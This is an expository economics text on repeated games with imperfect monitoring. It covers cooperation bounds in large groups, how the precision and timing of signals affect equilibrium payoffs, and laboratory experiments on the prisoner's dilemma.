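Sugaya and Wolitzky measure this gap for the prisoner's dilemma when players act very often, so that detectability and 1 − δ shrink together and only the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ matters. For each player to get a payoff of 1 − x, this ratio must be at least about 1/(5x), and a ratio of 3.4/x² is enough. For a payoff of 0.9 each (x = 0.1), the ratio must be at least about 2, and a ratio of about 340 is enough.

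Part of the gap is a constant factor of about 17, which is unsurprising because the bound uses no special features of the prisoner's dilemma. The rest is a factor of 1/x, because the bound captures how patience and monitoring trade off but not how both affect the distance from full cooperation.

### Signals that reveal little about any one player

Sugaya and Wolitzky open their paper on large groups with David Hume's view that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people could not. Large groups struggle partly because a signal of everyone's combined actions hardly responds to any one person's action.

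*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* measures this with differential privacy. Signals satisfy the condition with parameters ε and γ if, whenever one player changes action and turns the profile a into a′, every group E of signals satisfies

P(E | a) ≤ e^ε × P(E | a′) + γ

When both parameters are small, no player can change the probability of any group of signals by much. Total variation distance corresponds to the case ε = 0.

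Suppose stage-game payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Then, in any perfect public equilibrium and after any history, no player can gain more in the current period by deviating than

δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

The limit holds because continuation payoffs also lie between 0 and 1, so a deviation that barely changes the signals barely changes the player's expected continuation payoff. A version of the limit also holds when players use private strategies or see private signals.

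The paper's main examples involve large groups. In one, everyone sees a noisy count of how many players chose each action. In another, many firms compete as in Green and Porter's model and see only the price. If the noise is held fixed, ε + γ shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so players play almost as if each period were the only one. Adding more signals of the same kind weakens this conclusion only gradually, because their combined γ is at most the sum of the separate values and their combined ε can grow more slowly than the sum.

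This limit applies after every history, while the square-root bound applies on average. Suppose 1,000 players with payoffs between 0 and 1 see the share who cooperated, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One player moves the share by 0.001, which is a hundredth of a standard deviation. The total variation distance is then 0.004 and detectability is 0.0001. Because payoffs between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, the two limits are:

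| δ | Limit on the gain after any history | Limit on the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.022 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.050 |
| 0.999 | 4.0 | 0.16 |

At δ = 0.999, the limit for single histories rules out nothing, because no gain can exceed 1. The limit on the average still rules out most cooperation if cooperating substantially lowers a player's own payoff.

### Information per player

When actions translate imperfectly into outcomes, any fixed amount of information becomes too little to support cooperation once there are enough players. Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate this with N players who see only whether anyone defected. If actions translate perfectly into outcomes, one defection always shows, so this signal can support cooperation at the same δ in a group of any size. Now suppose each player accidentally defects 1% of the time. With 100 players, all the others cooperate in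 about 37% of periods, so one player's choice still often determines the signal. With 1,000 players, this happens in only 0.004% of periods, and the signal shows a defection almost regardless of what any one player does.

In the general model, each player's action produces an individual outcome with some independent noise, and the signal depends on actions only through these outcomes. Mutual information measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcomes on average. The channel capacity C is the highest mutual information that any pattern of play can produce. It can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of possible signals, so for a yes-or-no signal it is at most about 0.69.

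Two inequalities connect capacity to incentives. A deviation can change the signal distribution substantially only if the signal reveals a lot about that player's outcome, so mutual information limits detectability. And because the noise is independent across players, the information that the signal carries about each of them adds up to at most C. The average detectability of a player's deviation is therefore at most a constant times C/N. Substituting this into the general bound gives

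average gain per player ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × C/N] × √2(1 − 2b)/b × R

where b is the smallest probability of any individual outcome and R is the range of stage-game payoffs.

The formula shows how the requirements grow with the size of the group, but its constants are loose. With b = 0.1, δ = 0.99 and a yes-or-no signal, it limits the average gain to a tenth of the payoff range only when the group has more than about 880,000 members. Earlier methods, adapted to this setting, rule out cooperation only if (1 − δ)²N is large relative to the logarithm of the number of signals, whereas the new result requires only that (1 − δ)N is large relative to C. With 10,000 players and δ = 0.999, (1 − δ)²N is 0.01 and (1 − δ)N is 10.

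If a group sees only one price or one total, C stays bounded as the group grows, so 1/(1 − δ) must grow at least in proportion to N. If each member has a separate signal, as sellers with individual ratings do, C grows with N, and a larger group does not in itself require more patient players. The same is true if players meet in pairs and each sees what their partner did.

The limit applies to the average player, so a few players can still have strong incentives. For example, a shop may have thousands of customers who already want to buy if they expect good quality, and only the shop is tempted to cheat. A single signal about the shop's quality can be enough to deter it, however many customers there are.

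### Random audits

A group can come close to this limit by auditing its members at random. Suppose that in each period, each member's outcome becomes public with some small probability, independently of the others. Very patient groups can then sustain almost any payoffs covered by the converse above if the audit probability is large compared with (1 − δ) × log N. When a group grows from 100 to 10,000 members, log N doubles, so doubling the audit probability is enough. The total information required is within a factor of about log N of the minimum set by the impossibility result.

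The usual proof with payoff transfers fails here because small transfers for each of many players add up to a large change in the group's payoffs. Sugaya and Wolitzky instead divide the game into long blocks. During a block, each player accumulates rewards and penalties that depend only on that player's own signals, and the group delivers them through the payoffs it aims for in the next block. Most players' totals stay small because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

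Occasionally, a player's total becomes too large to settle, and the group has to abandon its plan for the rest of the block. The chance that this happens to at least one player rises with the size of the group, and keeping it small requires the extra factor of log N.

The theorem assumes that the gain from deviating doesn't grow with the size of the group. It would not apply, for example, to firms that can win an entire market by undercutting their rivals if that market grows with the number of firms. It also requires separate signals, and Sugaya and Wolitzky don't know whether it holds without them.

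### When the whole group shares every punishment

Groups that punish collectively need far more patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider co-linear equilibria, in which all players' continuation payoffs move along a single line, as when all players are punished together. Play in these equilibria stays close to that of a one-period game unless 1/(1 − δ) grows almost exponentially with N.

The best collective rule punishes everyone when too few members have good outcomes. In a large group, the number of good outcomes is approximately normal, with a standard deviation proportional to √N. At most thresholds, one member's shirking therefore raises the chance of punishment by only a small proportion, and the losses from false alarms exceed the gains from cooperation. A very low threshold avoids this by making punishment extremely rare. But one member is then extremely unlikely to determine whether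 the group is punished, so deterring shirking takes an enormous punishment. Partners face the same problem when noise is continuous and periods are short. In both cases, the required punishment eventually exceeds anything the players can lose.

The group from earlier, in which each member's own signal is bad with probability 0.1 after work and 0.4 after shirking, shows how fast the requirement grows. As before, everyone gets 2 if all work, and shirking gains 1. A bad signal has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a good one 0.67, and collective punishment is worthwhile only if the average ratio across members is above 1.5. That happens when more than a quarter of the signals are bad. The least patient group that can cooperate therefore punishes in exactly those cases:

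| Members | Chance of a false alarm per period | Largest 1 − δ that allows cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.0047 |
| 50 | 0.0010 | 0.00012 |
| 100 | 0.000004 | 0.0000004 |

If the members discount the future by 5% a year, a group of 100 would need a fresh set of equally informative signals about every four minutes. If each member instead pays the others after their own bad signal, δ only has to be at least 0.625 for a group of any size.

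More precise information about the members' outcomes would not help, because the table already assumes that the group sees every member's signal.

Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that large groups in practice tend to single out offenders. For example, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel, has more than 7,000 members who make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. It monitors each producer's sales, and those who break its rules can face fines, the impounding of their syrup and eventually the seizure of their farms.

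## When better information raises payoffs and when it lowers them

In perfect public equilibria, more precise signals can only help, apart from one technical exception. This result does not extend to private strategies. It also does not cover the timing of signals, and players can sometimes cooperate much better when they learn the same outcomes later.

### Adding noise to a signal

A garbling of a signal is a second signal made by adding noise to the first. After the true outcome y′, a random process reports y with probability φ(y | y′). The players' actions affect the report only through the true outcome, so its distribution is

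p(y | a) = Σ φ(y | y′) p′(y′ | a)

with the sum running over all true outcomes y′.

Suppose the original partners rely on a bookkeeper who reports the wrong outcome one time in ten. A bad report then has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if both work and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 if one shirks. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.33, and the best strongly symmetric payoff falls from 1.67 to 1.25. The partners must also be more patient, with δ at least 0.77 instead of 0.67.

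This comparison assumes that the partners cannot work out the true outcome from their earnings. Wolitzky points out that economists usually hold average payoffs fixed when they compare signals, which changes what players receive after each signal. To keep the average fixed here, a partner who works would have to receive 4.25 after a good report and −8.25 after a bad one, instead of 3 and −7.

Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that replacing a garbled signal with the original never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs. He showed this for pure strategies, and the argument also covers perfect public equilibria in which players randomize.

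Take any equilibrium payoff that the partners can reach with the bookkeeper's reports, together with the action profile and continuation payoffs w(y) that sustain it. Now let them see the true outcome, and after each outcome y′ promise them the average of what they would have been promised before:

w′(y′) = Σ φ(y | y′) w(y)

Whatever a partner does, the expected continuation payoff is the same as before, so every incentive constraint still holds. Each w′(y′) is an average of equilibrium payoffs, so it is also in the set of equilibrium payoffs if that set is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The old set is then self-generating under the better signal, and all its payoffs remain equilibrium payoffs.

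A public die makes the set of equilibrium payoffs convex and lets the partners reproduce the bookkeeper's mistakes. Kandori's original result doesn't need a die because it assumes a continuous signal, which already makes the set convex.

Without convexity, noise can raise payoffs. Very patient partners without a die average only about 1.54 because they have to shirk for three whole periods after every bad outcome. If nearly a third of bad outcomes went unnoticed, the partners would randomly skip some punishments, as they could with a die. Three periods would then be almost exactly the right punishment, and their payoff would rise to about 1.67.

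### When noise strictly lowers payoffs

The same construction shows where the loss comes from. At δ = 0.95, the best symmetric equilibrium with the bookkeeper's reports gives each partner a continuation payoff of 1.25 after a good report and 1.031 after a bad one. If the partners see the true outcome and reproduce the bookkeeper's mistakes, these payoffs average 1.228 after a good outcome and 1.053 after a bad one. The difference is still the 0.175 that deters shirking, but the higher payoff is now below 1.25, so the partners can raise both by 0.022 without weakening anyone's incentive to work. Repeating this gain in every period lifts the payoff from 1.25 to 1.67.

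The argument requires noise that can turn any outcome into any report, and an equilibrium that sometimes destroys payoff. Kandori identified the directions in which the payoff set expands. For very patient players, Kim and Obara (2025) prove in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* that, under these two conditions, a better signal strictly raises the highest weighted payoff that the half-space method allows.

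If the partners have separate signals and pay each other money, no payoff is destroyed and the second condition fails. Misreported signals raise the payment after a bad report from 3.33 to 4.17 and the minimum δ from 0.625 to 0.676, but each partner still gets 2.

### Rare but precise information

Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked by garbling. Suppose the partners could replace the bookkeeper with an auditor who always reports the true outcome but visits in only one period in ten, chosen at random. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, because the auditor's reports are stronger evidence but the bookkeeper's come every period.

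Very patient partners prefer the auditor. A bad audit is four times as likely if one partner shirks, so the partners can get a payoff of 1.67 by ignoring periods without an audit. They have to punish each bad audit ten times as hard as they would if audits came every period, which is possible only if δ is at least 0.952.

Kim and Obara generalize this with weighted garbling, which allows each outcome y′ of the better signal to have its own weight γ(y′), zero or positive:

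p(y | a) = Σ γ(y′) φ(y | y′) p′(y′ | a)

The weights must be the same for every action profile. In the example, a period with an audit has weight 10 and a period without one has weight 0. With these weights, the bookkeeper's report is a garbling of the auditor's report in audited periods.

Their proof uses the half-space method. For any future payoff changes x(y) that work with the noisier signal, define new ones for the better signal:

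x′(y′) = γ(y′) Σ φ(y | y′) x(y)

The expected changes are the same for every action profile, so incentives are unaffected. Because the weights are never negative, the weighted sum of the changes is still zero or negative after every outcome. Therefore, no score falls. The new changes may be much larger than the old ones, as with the tenfold punishment after an audit. The half-space method does not limit their size, but at a given δ the players may be unable to deliver them. The ranking therefore holds only in the limit as players become patient, whereas Kandori's holds at every δ.

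Under this ordering, a camera that works one day in a hundred is as useful to very patient partners as one that always works, because it reveals exactly what they did on the days it works and they lose little by waiting.

For pure-strategy symmetric equilibria in partnerships, Kim and Obara compare signals by their highest and lowest likelihood ratios. A signal ranks strictly higher if its highest ratio is higher and its lowest ratio is lower, both when everyone is supposed to work and when nobody is. How often each ratio occurs doesn't matter. When both partners should work, the true outcome has ratios of 0.67 and 4, while the bookkeeper's reports have ratios of 0.71 and 2.33, so the true outcome passes this part of the test. As before, the highest ratio sets the best symmetric payoff. The lowest ratio matters for the worst symmetric payoff, because players already at that payoff can only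 be offered rewards.

These rankings are useful mainly where the folk theorem fails, as it does in a partnership with one shared signal. If the signals already let very patient players reach almost every feasible payoff, better signals cannot enlarge the limit set of equilibrium payoffs.

### When conditions change over time

Many relationships take place in changing conditions, such as rising and falling demand. In a stochastic game, the payoffs in each period depend on a state that all players see, and the players' actions may affect how the state changes.

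Next period's state can then be evidence about today's actions. If effort makes a boom more likely, a slump suggests that somebody shirked. But the state also limits what the players can do next, because a punishment that works in a boom may be impossible in a slump. Kandori's argument averages continuation payoffs across signals. Here it may average payoffs from different states, and the players may be unable to achieve that average in the state that arises. Kim showed in 2019 that at a fixed δ a more informative combination of state and signal can shrink the equilibrium set.

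Kim and Obara show that the problem disappears for very patient players if the game does not get stuck in particular states, because a temporary slump hardly affects long-run payoffs. In one of their examples, the next state is equally likely to be either of two states, whatever the players do. One signal is right two-thirds of the time about whether both players cooperated. The other is right three-quarters of the time before the first state and less often before the second. Under ordinary garbling, the second signal ranks higher only if its accuracy before the second state is at least 7/12. Under weighted garbling, it ranks higher even if it is pure noise before that state, because patient players can wait for periods in which it is precise.

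Better information about the future can be harmful. Kim and Obara cite a 2015 result by Kloosterman on games where players see each other's actions and also receive forecasts of the next state. In these games, sharper forecasts can shrink the equilibrium set at a given δ. Players who don't know whether a bad state is coming need only enough incentive on average, but players who know need enough incentive in each case.

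### Learning the results later

The same reasoning applies to information about past actions. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) showed that partners who punish each other at the same time can earn higher payoffs if reports of those actions arrive late.

Suppose the partners receive the outcomes of four periods together at the end of the fourth. They work throughout and risk punishment only if all four outcomes are bad. This has probability 0.0001 if both always work and 0.0004 if one of them shirks once, so the likelihood ratio is still 4. Deterring one period of shirking therefore still costs 1/3 in expected false alarms. But that single threat deters shirking in each of the four periods, because the partners don't know during the block whether the earlier outcomes were good or bad. The cost per period is a quarter of what it was, and the best payoff rises from 1.67 to 1.92. With a delay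 of t periods, very patient partners get

v = π − g / [t(l − 1)]

Shirking more than once is even less attractive. Shirking twice gains 2 but raises the expected punishment by 5, and shirking in all four periods gains 4 but raises it by 85.

The partners must not learn any outcomes before the block ends. If they found out that the first outcome was good, punishment would no longer be possible, and both would shirk for the rest of the block. They would also have to receive their earnings late, because earnings reveal outcomes.

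Four bad outcomes in a row are so rare that only extremely patient partners can use them. Punishing three or more bad outcomes out of four is slightly less efficient but requires far less patience:

| Reports arrive | Partners punish if | Payoff of very patient partners | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | The outcome is bad | 1.67 | 0.667 |
| Every 2 periods | Both outcomes are bad | 1.83 | 0.951 |
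| Every 4 periods | At least three outcomes are bad | 1.89 | 0.986 |
| Every 4 periods | All four outcomes are bad | 1.92 | 0.9994 |

Kandori's theorem is consistent with this, because it compares signals that everyone sees at the end of each period. The delayed version keeps the precision of the outcomes and changes only their timing.

### Linking periods when players know different things

Chan and Zhang (2019), in *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking*, ask which kinds of information let players reduce punishment by linking many periods. They study a contract that can penalize two players after T periods and transfer money between them, but cannot bring in outside money.

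With a public signal, linking periods does not reduce the expected penalty needed to enforce work. In the partnership example, that penalty is 0.33 per partner for one period. With two periods, the expected penalty is still 0.33 after a good outcome in the first. After a bad outcome, it must be 3.33 higher to deter shirking in the first period, so it is at least 3.67. The average is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 3.67 = 0.67, exactly twice the penalty for one period.

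At the other extreme, each partner privately sees their own reading of the project's result. Each reading is bad with probability 0.1 if both work and 0.4 if one shirks, and the two readings are independent given the partners' actions. A partner's penalty depends only on the other's readings, so neither gains by misreporting. If both work for 1,000 periods, each should see about 100 bad readings. The contract can exempt the first 70 and impose a penalty of slightly more than 3.33 for each one after that. Each partner's expected penalty is then about 0.10 per period instead of 0.33.

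The allowance barely weakens incentives, because the chance of fewer than 70 bad readings is below one in a thousand, and a partner cannot tell from their own readings that this is happening. Over 100,000 periods, the allowance could be 9,700 of an expected 10,000 bad readings, which lowers the loss to about 0.01. With a public signal the same contract would fail, because a partner who saw few bad outcomes would know the allowance was unlikely to run out and start shirking.

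In the cases in between, a partner who has seen unusually few bad readings expects the other to have seen few as well, which seems to bring back the problem. Chan and Zhang's main result is that the payoff loss still falls to almost zero over long horizons unless the readings are perfectly correlated.

The reason is that when the partners' results are imperfectly correlated, each expects the other's to be less extreme than their own. If the correlation is one half, a partner who has seen 30 fewer bad readings than normal expects the other to have seen only 15 fewer. When the number of bad readings is low enough to weaken incentives, at least one partner must therefore have results the other would have thought very unlikely. The contract adds a side bet that makes up for the weakened incentives at the expense of a partner who thought that situation nearly impossible. Both partners then believe,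 whatever they have seen, that their own incentives are almost intact.

A condition from Robert Aumann separates these cases. An event is self-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone knows it has happened. Long-run linking can remove almost all of a loss exactly when the loss does not depend on self-evident information, and a public signal is always self-evident.

Chan and Zhang also show that private instructions can help when the signal is public. If a correlating device privately tells each player what to do, and occasionally tells one of them to shirk, players no longer know how strongly a public outcome counts against them. For any outcome that a contract can strictly enforce, a nearby outcome can be enforced over a long horizon with almost no loss. The partners who inspect each other by shirking at random create the same kind of private knowledge for themselves.

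### Vague signals and private strategies

Mailath and colleagues show that private strategies can reverse Kandori's result in games of only two periods. In each of their three examples, an equilibrium in private strategies gives every player more than any perfect public equilibrium does, and more than any equilibrium would if the players could see each other's actions.

In the first example, two players each choose one of three actions. If their choices match, both get 0. Otherwise one gets 1 and the other gets 2. In the only equilibrium of the one-period game, both choose at random and average 1. They would average 1.5 if they could avoid matching, but that requires that neither know exactly what the other is about to do.

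The public signal after the first period rules out one of the other player's actions and leaves two equally likely. For example, it may reveal that the first choices didn't match. Both players then repeat their first choices, and each does best by repeating because the other's action is still uncertain. Their expected total payoff over the two periods is 2.5. If they saw the first choices exactly, they could do no better than choose at random again, for an expected total of 2.

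In the second example, the equilibrium gives each player 13 over the two periods, while the best perfect public equilibrium gives 6. In the first period, player 1 could gain 1 by cheating, and player 2 mixes between two actions. The signal reveals nothing about player 2's choice if player 1 is honest, but matches it perfectly if player 1 cheats. Player 2 never learns whether player 1 cheated, but follows a rule that picks a second-period action based on player 2's first choice and the signal. If player 1 was honest, the rule produces an even mixture. If player 1 cheated, it always produces the action that is worse for player 1, who loses 2.

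A small change to either the payoffs or the signal probabilities leaves a similar equilibrium in this construction, but after almost any small change to both, the only equilibrium is for the players to repeat the one-period outcome. The first example survives small changes in the signal. The third, which has three players, also survives them if the players randomize. Its signal shows that someone deviated but not who, so the other two players draw different conclusions about who did and respond in a way that hurts the deviator.

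The paradox also appears in infinitely repeated games. In *Less is More* (2006), Kandori and Obara describe a prisoner's dilemma in which equilibrium payoffs approach full efficiency as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' hidden actions.

A change to the backup partnership shows how this can happen. In that partnership, the payoff from the two-state machine approaches 1.5. Suppose the probability of a bad signal when one partner shirks falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the same as when both work. The signal then no longer responds to a partner who shirks while the other works, yet the payoff approaches 1.71 because an honest partner is less likely to fail an inspection by accident.

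### How much secrecy helps patient players

Delaying reports can prevent most of the payoff loss from false alarms. Yet when very patient players can transfer payoffs, a mediator who keeps the signals secret improves on public equilibria by at most a logarithmic factor, as noted earlier. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) explain why in *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* and show how the loss depends on the shape of the set of feasible payoffs.

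The rounded set of payoffs used earlier to show that transfers work without money has an edge with radius of curvature r, which lies a distance ε inside the payoffs from mutual work. With separate 0.1/0.4 signals, the transfers fit inside the set only if ε × r is at least about 11 × (1 − δ).

In a game with finitely many actions, the efficient point is a corner of the feasible set. A rounded set can get close to a corner only if its radius r shrinks with its distance from the corner, so the loss ε is proportional to √(1 − δ). Making 1 − δ a hundred times smaller then makes the loss only ten times smaller. If the feasible set instead has a smoothly curved edge, as when firms can choose any output, r can stay fixed and the loss falls in proportion to 1 − δ.

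A mediator could instead run reviews of about 1/(1 − δ) periods, like the performance reviews described earlier, and fail the players if the number of good signals is at least z standard deviations below its average. A higher z produces fewer false alarms, but it also reduces the chance that a single signal decides the result, which shrinks with the normal density at z. For the reviews to deter deviations, z can therefore grow only like √(−ln(1 − δ)), which is 2.1 at δ = 0.99 and only 3.7 at δ = 0.999999.

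The resulting loss is smaller than √(1 − δ) by roughly this factor. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no strategy improves on this rate at a corner, and they give a one-sided prisoner's dilemma in which reviews achieve it. On a smoothly curved edge, reviews do worse than transfers because they rely on rare, large punishments. Secrecy reduces the loss there by at most a constant factor.

In most of the work that finds large gains from secrecy, by contrast, players cannot transfer payoffs:

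- Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce require the partners to behave identically, so they can only destroy payoff.
- In the cartel that Sannikov and Skrzypacz study, the price cannot show who overproduced. Rahman's mediator, who gives the firms random private instructions, can tell them apart and restores the folk theorem.
- In a 1987 model by Holmström and Milgrom, a worker makes an effort in many periods but is paid only at the end, so there is no future payoff to move around.

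The original partnership belongs in this group, which is why delayed reports make such a difference there. With separate signals, the loss shrinks towards zero even without a delay.

The comparison also assumes that every signal has some minimum probability. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that noise with unlimited likelihood ratios, such as normal noise, might speed up convergence, because more patient players could wait for stronger evidence. They also warn that rates of convergence leave out constants that can matter more when δ is not very close to 1. In earlier work, they found that privacy can be very valuable to less patient players, for example by helping firms that compete in several markets collude.

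## What laboratory experiments show

Economists test parts of this theory by paying students to play repeated games on computers. Since nobody can play forever, the computer ends each game at random, and the probability that a game continues after each round serves as δ. The experiments below all use a prisoner's dilemma. When a game ends, each subject starts again with a new partner and can learn from earlier games.

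Experimenters choose the payoffs and signal probabilities, so they can calculate the best symmetric payoff, π − g/(l − 1), and compare this limit with what subjects earned.

### Noise and earnings

Aoyagi and Fréchette recruited 240 students to play the two-firm game with exponential noise described earlier. A firm earns 15 points if it restricts output and the other does not. The continuation probability was 0.9, and subjects saw their points only after a game ended, so they could not use their earnings to infer the other firm's actions during play. One control group received no signal at all. Subjects in another saw the other firm's action but changed partners every round, so they had no future benefit to gain from cooperating.

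The table expresses earnings as a share of the gain from full cooperation, so the 16 points that each firm earns if both expand count as 0 and the 25 points if both restrict output as 100%:

| Treatment | Highest likelihood ratio | Best symmetric payoff | Subjects' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions visible | Infinite | 100% | 85% |
| Noise β = 1 | 7.39 | 95% | 77% |
| Noise β = 4 | 1.65 | 49% | 70% |
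| Noise β = 10 | 1.22 | 0 | 47% |
| No signal | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| New partner every round | – | 0 | 42% |

Earnings fell as noise grew, as the theory predicts, but much less steeply than the theoretical limit. Subjects earned less than the limit when noise was low and more when it was high. Earnings were almost identical across treatments at first, but the differences grew with experience. By the last game, 85% of subjects opened by cooperating in the three treatments where symmetric cooperation is possible, compared with 41% in the others.

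These shares overstate how often both firms cooperated. When one firm restricts output and the other expands, they average 21.5 points, which is 61% of the gain. Very patient players could get close to that average at any finite level of noise by taking turns, as in the backup partnership, so earning 47% at β = 10 does not show that subjects did better than the best equilibrium. Without any signal, the only equilibrium is to expand in every round, so equilibrium play cannot explain the 27% earned there.

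Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, added noise to the actions themselves. Their 384 subjects played games with a continuation probability of 7/8. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. The computer switched a subject's choice to the opposite one with a fixed probability. Both players saw the resulting actions, but neither knew which action the partner had chosen. With an error rate of 1/8, a defection is seven times as likely from a partner who chose to defect as from one who chose to cooperate.

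Each decision to cooperate adds the same amount to the pair's total whatever the partner does. The share of the possible gain that subjects earned is therefore simply the rate at which they chose to cooperate:

| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Subjects | Likelihood ratio | Best symmetric payoff, share of gain | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 72 | 7 | 0 | 32% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 52 | 7 | 72% | 49% |
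| 5 | 1/8 | 64 | 7 | 87% | 61% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 90 | 7 | 94% | 59% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 58 | 15 | 98% | 82% |
| 8 | 0 | 48 | Infinite | 100% | 78% |

The calculated limits assume that players punish each other at the same time and can use a public die. The best evidence for triggering this joint punishment is a round in which both actions come out as defection. This happens once in 64 rounds if both players choose to cooperate, and is seven times as likely if one of them chooses to defect. A round in which exactly one action, whichever player's, comes out as defection is only 3.6 times as likely if one player chooses to defect. When the benefit is 8, players who punish only after both actions come out as defection can earn 5.0 points per round out of a possible 5.25, while the subjects earned about 3.4.

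According to FORRT's atlas of replications, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, kept expected payoffs fixed and changed only what players saw. Each player's expected payoff was 42.2 points if both cooperated and 19.8 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector's expected payoff was 50.2 and the partner's was 11.8. The continuation probability was 0.9. One group saw the partner's action. In the other two groups, each player's action produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. In one of these groups, both players saw both signals, and in the other, each privately saw only the signal about the partner.

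| Information | Subjects | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions visible | 66 | 65% | 46% | $32.91 |
| Public signals | 68 | 73% | 58% | $34.87 |
| Private signals | 72 | 61% | 46% | $31.92 |

With public signals, the highest likelihood ratio is 9 and the best symmetric payoff is 41.2 points, or 96% of the gain. Subjects averaged about 32.8 points, well below this limit but above the 28.1 points they would get if both defected forever after the first bad signal.

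One experiment found more cooperation with noisy public signals than with visible actions, the reverse of what Aoyagi and Fréchette found. Fudenberg and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between an error rate of 1/16 and no errors. Across these experiments, a small amount of noise had no consistent effect on cooperation.

In theory, private signals make cooperation much harder, but in the laboratory, subjects with private signals cooperated as often as those who saw each other's actions. *Private Monitoring Revisited* compares several sets of payoffs and finds that subjects are more likely to cooperate under public signals than under private ones only when the benefit of cooperation is low relative to its cost.

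### Leniency and the strength of the signal

More noise makes a bad signal weaker evidence of a deviation, which is a reason to forgive it. But noise also makes the signal respond less to a deviation, so deterring one may require more punishment. Either effect can be larger. In Fudenberg and colleagues' game with a benefit of 8, players who see actions without errors can punish every defection without lowering their payoffs, while those who face errors should forgive single defections. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's game, more noise requires more punishment. Under the best symmetric agreement, false alarms occur in 0.6% of rounds at β = 1 and in 12% at β = 4.

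Subjects mostly became more lenient when there was noise. Fudenberg and colleagues measured how many subjects who had always cooperated kept cooperating after first seeing their partner defect. When the benefit of cooperation was 8, 42% did so with no errors, 77% with an error rate of 1/16 and 66% with an error rate of 1/8. In the experiment with three kinds of information, subjects who had cooperated and then got a bad signal cooperated again 41% of the time when they saw actions, 55% when signals were public and 47% when signals were private.

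Fudenberg and colleagues found that leniency raised payoffs in their experiment when they simulated each strategy against the mix that subjects actually used. With a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, defecting only after the partner defected twice in a row earned 29.7 points per game. Defecting forever after any defection earned 24.0, and always defecting earned 21.0.

Errors can also make a lenient strategy an equilibrium. Suppose both players forgive one round with a defection but defect forever after two such rounds in a row. Without errors, a player could defect in the first round without being punished. With errors, an accidental defection in the next round would then trigger permanent defection, and this risk lowers the player's expected future payoff. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, with a benefit of 8, this strategy is an equilibrium at error rates between about 3% and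 28%.

In Aoyagi and Fréchette's game, subjects were more lenient at β = 4 than at β = 1, even though the best agreement would have them punish more. Most of them appear to have cooperated when the latest signal was above a threshold and defected when it was below. For a subject who always opened by cooperating, the estimated threshold was about 15.4 at β = 1 and 9.4 at β = 4, compared with about 15.6 and 14.2 in the best symmetric agreement. At β = 4, subjects therefore cooperated after many signals that they would have had to punish to deter each other from expanding. The comparison is rough, because punishment is permanent under the agreement, while subjects went back to cooperating after a good signal.

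Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, found the same mismatch when each player privately saw a signal that was correct with probability 0.9 or 0.6. A bad signal is 9 times as likely after defection as after cooperation at the higher accuracy, and 1.5 times as likely at the lower. They compared subjects' behaviour with an equilibrium in which each player is more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one. The gap between these two probabilities must leave the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At the same payoffs and patience, it has to be four times as large with the less accurate signal. Subjects instead retaliated more strongly when signals were more accurate.

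The two groups reached different conclusions about how subjects show leniency. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 65% of subjects in noisy games used strategies that depend on more than the last round, such as waiting for a second defection, against 28% in games without errors. Kayaba and colleagues estimate that about 70% of their subjects responded only to the latest signal but randomized, sometimes forgiving a bad one. The difference may come partly from the private signals and partly from the strategies that each group included in its estimates.

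### Signals that prove somebody defected

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether subjects can use conclusive evidence of a defection. Each player's action produced a public signal that was wrong with probability 0.2. In one treatment, the two signals were independent. In the other, they were always identical if both players chose the same action and independent otherwise, so a mismatch proved that exactly one player had defected.

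Two players who cooperate get 26 points each, and two who defect get 16 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 34 and the partner gets 8. With independent signals, symmetric cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 0.81. The actual probability was 0.8, so the best symmetric payoff is 16. With correlated signals, players can cooperate in every round and defect forever after a mismatch. A mismatch occurs with probability 0.68 after one player defects and never when both cooperate. This threat sustains 26 points each at any continuation probability above 0.54.

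In the last three games, the 136 subjects analyzed (of 144 who took part) cooperated 78% of the time with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones. Their average payoff was therefore close to 24 points in both treatments.

Many subjects understood the correlation. An estimated 56% used strategies that punish a mismatch between the two signals, and 40% defected forever after the first mismatch. When subjects cooperated and then saw a bad signal about their partner and a good one about themselves, they cooperated again 33% of the time with correlated signals and 79% of the time with independent ones. Some subjects defected in both treatments. With correlated signals, their partners caught and punished them, so cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds, compared with 9 points with independent signals.

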